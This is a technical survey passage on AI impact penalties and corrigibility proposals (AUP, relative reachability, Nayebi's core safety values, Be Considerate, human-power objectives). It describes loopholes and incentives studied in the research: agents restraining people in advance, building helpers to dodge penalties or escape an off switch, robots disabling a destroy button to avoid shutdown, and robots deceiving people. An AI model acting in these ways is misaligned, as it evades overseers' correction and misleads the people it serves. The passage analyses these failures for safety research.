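In the conveyor-belt world, the penalty for saving the vase gave the agent a reason to put it back. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can impede desirable change more than penalizing losses does. For example, if a cleaning robot freed a jammed elevator door, every goal on the other floors would become easier to achieve, and the absolute function would penalize the robot for each of these gains.

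Lindner and colleagues extend their chemical plant example to good side effects by supposing that the AI system finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. It should do so, but an impact penalty would encourage it to leave the carbon dioxide alone. They grant that surprises this good may be rare. A decrease-only measure wouldn't penalize the benefits, but it wouldn't reward them either.

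The summary function alone can't resolve this conflict. Freeing the elevator door and disabling the off switch could raise the same auxiliary values by the same amounts. The function would then give both actions the same penalty, because it depends only on these value differences. To penalize them differently, the designer has to change the goals or their weights, or add a separate rule about the switch.

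### Penalizing people's reactions

When Krakovna listed the design choices behind impact measures in 2018, she noted that the absolute function protects the off switch but violates asymmetry. Turner replied that there was another problem if relative reachability counted gains. The agent would have a reason to stop people from reacting to its actions at all, because when they respond by doing something new, they make some states easier to reach.

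Suppose a robot delivers planks, and the neighbors use them to build a footbridge. The far bank becomes easier to reach, which adds 0.1 to the absolute deviation. With the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for this 0.1 at every step while the bridge stands, so it has a reason to stop the neighbors or tear the bridge down.

Krakovna answered that the stepwise baseline was enough to prevent this, since the bridge becomes part of that baseline once the planks have arrived. If the designer used inaction rollouts, the penalty for the delivery itself would still include the bridge. The robot would therefore prefer deliveries that lead people to change less, which she considered desirable.

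Turner agreed that this would be good if the agent applied it as a reasonable person would, but he worried that an agent might restrain people in advance, as tightly as it could. The robot in the example could complete its delivery by leaving the planks in a locked shed. Nobody could then build a bridge, and the robot would avoid the penalty of 0.1. The stepwise baseline doesn't remove this incentive, because the robot acts before the neighbors do. Turner thought that ruling out such plans required a safeguard beyond the choice of baseline.

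The decrease-only function doesn't penalize the robot for the bridge, so the robot has no reason to lock the planks away. It would have a reason if the neighbors' reaction removed options, for instance if they used the planks to block a path.

### Attainable utility in corrigibility proposals

An agent that accepts correction is called *corrigible*, a term that *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) traces to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. By the 2015 paper's criteria, the agent pursues its ordinary goal unless someone presses its shutdown button, in which case it shuts down. It neither prevents people from pressing the button nor causes them to, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

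Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes attainable utility in a proposal to meet these criteria. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms. From the highest weight to the lowest, they are deference to a human, access to the off switch, truthfulness, caution and the task. The caution term is the paper's version of the AUP penalty:

(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

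Here b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, b′ is its belief afterward, and the uᵢ are k auxiliary functions that score states from 0 to 1. As in AUP, the penalty counts both gains and losses.

Nayebi's baseline differs from AUP's. It is an imagined no-op that leaves the world exactly as it was before the action, so the penalty includes changes that would have happened anyway, such as shutdown. If an auxiliary function is about the agent's power supply, which is one of the paper's suggestions, the caution term favors staying on.

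The two highest-ranked terms are meant to override this. Deference gives the agent +1 for waiting for a human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or for turning itself off. The switch-access term penalizes any change in the probability that the off switch works. It is a value-difference measure with one goal, chosen because it is important to the human. Disabling the switch lowers that goal's value from 1 to 0, so even a decrease-only function would penalize it. The absolute function also penalizes the agent for repairing a broken switch.

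However, the paper's formal definition counts even a disconnected switch as working. A switch works if a human's "off" leads to a shutdown state, but the paper defines shutdown states to include every state that follows a human's "off". The switch-access term is therefore always 0, and an implementation would need a separate test for whether the agent has shut down.

When the paper extends the proposal to many steps, it adds the condition that no action may increase the human's expected loss of control compared with a no-op. Actions that reduce this loss are allowed. This is a decrease-only comparison with a stepwise baseline, applied to the human's control instead of the agent's abilities, so it doesn't penalize the agent for making itself easier to correct.

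The proposal also changes the price of side effects. If the task reward lies between −B and B, the paper requires

α₄ · |c_min| > 2B · α₅

where α₄ is the weight on caution, α₅ is the weight on the task, and c_min is a constant between −1 and 0. For example, with B = 1, α₅ = 1 and c_min = −0.1, α₄ has to be above 20. A caution penalty of 0.1 then outweighs the difference between the worst and the best possible task result. For impacts of that size or larger, the penalty works like a hard constraint, so an agent whose auxiliary functions covered eggs could not make an omelette, however much anyone wanted one.

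Nayebi proposes estimating the caution term in language models from distances between their internal representations. He considers this workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but expects agents that use tools for hours to need richer training data. Overman and Bayati's penalty, developed for oversight in general, also favors correction if its baseline is deferring to a human, because deferring then incurs no penalty.

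## Whose goals are counted, tested on agents that share an environment

The switch-access term in Nayebi's proposal measures something that matters to a human, whereas every value function in relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward measures what the agent itself could achieve. The distinction often matters little. A broken vase, for example, is as useless to people as to a robot. It becomes important when the agent and the people around it have different abilities.

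Suppose a storeroom door locks when it closes, and somebody has wedged it open. A robot kicks the wedge away to get its cart through. The robot knows the door code, which takes one extra step to enter, but the cleaner doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal of fetching a mop from the storeroom has these values:

| Who fetches the mop | Door open | Door locked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
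| Cleaner | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Without discounting, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0 because the robot can open the door and put the wedge back, so it can still reach every state. The opposite mistake would occur if the robot gave the cleaner the only key. The measure would then count the robot's lost access as damage and leave out the cleaner's gain.

### Rewarding the agent for what others can expect

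*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the value functions of other agents instead. In its basic setting, one agent learns and completes a task, then other agents use the same environment. The first agent doesn't know exactly what the others want, so it has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). These may belong to several agents or be guesses about a single one.

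When the first agent finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward of γ · α₂ · F(s). The *caring coefficient* α₂ has the same role as β, and another coefficient, α₁, scales the agent's own reward. The researchers give three versions of F, where s₀ is the starting state:

| Variant | F(s) |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) · V(s) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s) among all V with P(V) > 0 |
| Negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀)) |

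The third is a value-difference measure. As with the future-task reward, it can be rewritten as

F(s) = Σ P(V) · V(s₀) − Σ P(V) · max(V(s₀) − V(s), 0)

The first sum is a constant. The second is the general formula with the starting-state baseline, the decrease-only function and the probabilities as weights.

The expected return has no baseline or summary function. Subtracting it from its value in the starting state gives a weighted sum of plain differences, so it fits the formula only as the basic future-task reward does, with gains canceling losses. The worst case doesn't fit because it uses only one value function, while the formula adds up contributions from all of them.

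The value functions also differ from those in the general formula. The other agents follow fixed policies, so V is the return they will get by acting as usual, which may be lower than the best return they could get.

### Where to leave the doll

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop paper from the same year, Alamdari and colleagues compare the variants in a gridworld where six agents take turns playing with a doll. Each agent enters by its own door and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The first agent must decide where to leave the doll.

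A corridor with made-up distances shows how the variants differ. The first agent's door is at square 0, three other agents enter at squares 1, 4 and 13, and the doll starts at square 10. Leaving aside the first agent's own walking, the possible places compare as follows:

| Doll left at | Average distance for the others | Longest distance | Average loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
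| Square 0 | 6 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Square 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Square 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Square 10 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Under expected return, the best place for the doll is square 4, although moving it there takes it six squares farther from the agent at square 13. Under the worst case, the best place is square 7, and squares 4 and 10 are equally good because the longest distance from each is 9, even though the average distance is 4 from square 4 and 6 from square 10. Under the penalty for negative change, it is best to leave the doll where it was.

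Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in their gridworld. With the expected return, the best policy put the doll near most of the agents. With the worst case, it minimized the doll's distance to the farthest agent. With the penalty for negative change, it left the doll in place, because moving it would have harmed one of the others. An agent with no extra reward took the doll with it.

They also tested an agent that used the expected-return formula with its own value functions, as if it would be the one to come back and play. This agent left the doll at its own door, square 0 in the corridor. The researchers describe this version as based on Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward. It has no reference agent, so it tests whose values to use, not the complete 2020 method.

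### Four scenes in a shared kitchen

The same comparison in a kitchen shows when the choice matters. Each cell gives the extra steps for the first agent and then for the next one, compared with the steps each would need from the starting state if it ignored the other:

| Scene | No extra reward | First agent's own values | Next agent's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
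| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scene, the food spoils unless the first agent closes the fridge. Both agents need the food, so either set of values gives the first agent a reason to close it. In the peanut scene, the next agent has an allergy. Cleaning the kitchen well enough for the first agent takes one step, but disinfecting it for the next agent takes two. In the salt scene, the first agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where the next agent needs an extra step to reach it.

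In the cookie scene, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps. The penalty for negative change would give the first agent no reason to turn on the oven.

The agent in the last column knew the next agent's value function exactly, so the experiment shows that this information helps, but not how to get it. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to acquire a realistic distribution over value functions, and warn that an agent with a wrong distribution might cause damage while trying to help.

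A simpler version depends only on whether others can start their tasks. In a building with a mail room, five agents need a key, but they have access to different rooms. The first agent gets credit for each of the five that could pick up the key. With α₂ = 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which two of them could enter. With α₂ = 5, it took the key farther, to a room open to four, and with α₂ = 25, it took the key to the common area, which was open to all five.

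### How much to care

In another gridworld, two agents at work at the same time each have to build a box, and there is only one key to the factory. The researchers gave the first agent its own reward plus α₂ times the other's reward at each step. This version uses rewards directly, so it has neither value functions nor a baseline. Alamdari and colleagues report these totals:

| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | What the first agent does |
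|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other use the key first |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's total reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's total by another 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1. In a version where the agents take turns, a high α₂ led the first agent to carry extra materials for the second, and their average reward fell.

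Caring about one agent can also be a reason to restrict another. In the paper's example, three agents are heading to an exit. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through. With a caring coefficient of 1 for agent 2, the first agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 itself, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. A penalty for negative change wouldn't reward the fence if agent 3 was going to cross the garden anyway, because the starting value for agent 2 would already include that loss.

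All three variants of F have two problems. People's rewards may be on very different scales, which is hard to correct with the caring coefficients. The agent may also avoid finishing. If the others' expected return is −200, then at γ = 0.99 and α₂ = 1 each step of delay reduces the discounted loss by about 2, while the agent may lose only 1 in reward for taking the step. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-return variant if γ = 1, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. An agent that might never finish would then have an expected return of minus infinity.

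### When the agent builds a helper

An agent can also avoid a penalty by having something else act for it. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes *indexical* measures, which refer to the agent's own abilities, from *non-indexical* measures, which don't. Relative reachability and AUP are indexical. His non-indexical example is "twenty billion questions", which compares the expected values of very many variables in the actual and baseline states, much as his proposal with Levinstein does.

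Suppose a robot has to move 100 crates, and each one it moves adds 0.1 to a non-indexical measure. With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the penalties add up to 10 before discounting. The robot could instead build a helper that moves the crates, and then take no-ops forever. Only building the helper can then be penalized, because the robot takes a no-op at each later step, so the actual state matches the baseline state and the deviation is 0.

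In a deterministic world, this works for any deviation measure, indexical or not. The helper can then pursue the task as it likes, provided the robot remains able to do nothing.

The inaction baseline closes this loophole for non-indexical measures. In that baseline the robot never built the helper, so all the crates are still in place, and the measure counts every crate that has moved, whoever moved it.

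Krakovna replied that this is the stepwise baseline's usual problem with delayed effects. With rollouts, the robot's penalty at the step when it builds the helper includes what the helper will do later. If the helper moves one crate per step, starting one step later, the kth crate adds 0.1 · γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, the total is about 6.3. The robot would get the same discounted total by moving the crates itself on the same schedule, so delegating the work no longer lowers the penalty for moving them.

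In Armstrong's original example, only the agent could earn the auxiliary reward, by pressing a red button, and its helper never went near the button. Krakovna pointed out that designers could choose auxiliary goals that any helper would be bound to achieve, such as being in any state except the one before the agent built the helper. Armstrong thought this would require a general way to recognize helpers, which he considered very hard. Krakovna answered that the agent would only have to recognize the starting state.

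He also objected that building a helper might still be penalized less than any other useful action, because a helper can control its effects so finely. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters and added that a helper in effect switches the agent to the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, which could spare a driving agent the repeated penalties for steering along a winding road.

### Why helpers matter more for gains than for losses

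Even with rollouts or the inaction baseline, an indexical measure depends on what the agent could do, and the helper may be able to do more. Whether this gap matters depends on the summary function.

Together, the robot and its helper can do at least as much as the robot alone. If the robot's own value for some goal has fallen by 0.2, the pair's value has therefore fallen by at most 0.2. A decrease-only penalty still covers every loss of the pair's abilities.

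The same inequality works against the designer when the pair gains value. Suppose the robot's value for getting into a vault is 0.5 in the baseline. It builds a helper that could raise the pair's value to 0.9 but ignores any order from the robot about the vault. The robot's own value stays at 0.5, so the absolute function gives a penalty of 0 even though the pair has gained 0.4. Armstrong concludes that limits on what the agent *could* do become limits on what the helper *actually* does. The helper may gain a dangerous ability as long as it doesn't use that ability to achieve an auxiliary goal.

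This weakens the protection that the absolute function gave the off switch. A robot could leave its own switch alone and build a helper without an off switch. Once the robot is off, its attainable values are 0 whether or not the helper is still running.

Other people's value functions aren't indexical in Armstrong's sense. If a helper locks the storeroom, the cleaner loses as much as if the robot had locked it, and the loss counts in full under the inaction baseline.

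### Measuring people's power

Recent work measures people's abilities directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an AI system whose only objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals. They revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which notes that AUP and reachability measures take the agent's perspective.

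In the 2026 version, a goal g is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the storeroom. The person's capability C(s, g) is 1 if the goal holds in state s. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γₕ · E[C(next state, g)]

or 0 if no further step is possible. This is a discounted probability of success, given a model of how the person would act if they had that goal and given the robot's own policy. The power of person h, in bits, is

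Iₕ(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals, whether or not the person has them. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 · 0.25) = 0 bits.

The measure keeps the general formula's value function for each goal and its sum over many goals. Heitzig and Potham call the capability a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They drop the baseline and the summary function because the robot tries to raise people's power, not preserve what they had. They mention that a designer could add a constraint that long-term human power must not fall below its starting value. This would bring back a starting-state baseline, though they note that the robot might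 be unable to meet the constraint.

Without a separate difference for each goal, a gained option can make up for a lost one, as in the sushi example with empowerment. If someone was certain to achieve one goal, and a robot made that goal impossible but another one certain, the person's power would stay the same.

Trade-offs between people are stricter. Present power across a population is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ(s))

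where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls, however much the other gains. The expected return in the doll example had allowed one agent's loss to pay for the others' gains.

### What a robot does with such an objective

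Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a human's way. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside. An impact penalty alone would give a robot no reason to do this, because doing nothing brings the lowest penalty.

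The objective doesn't guarantee that the robot accepts shutdown. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press one of the buttons too often or considers its help too valuable.

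*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that counting people's goals avoids a weakness of empowerment. In one example, a robot can give a human either a board of seven useless switches or the ability to reach any of four goals. The human then has three steps. With the switches, the human can flip one or none at each step, which makes eight choices per step and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the goals, the human can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and an empowerment of only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the human's empowerment would choose the switches, although the human could then reach no goal.

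Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the robot's model of the people around it, or in the set of goals, could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the robot overestimates what people can do. The robot might also deceive people about one another's behavior if false beliefs helped them coordinate and reach more of their goals.
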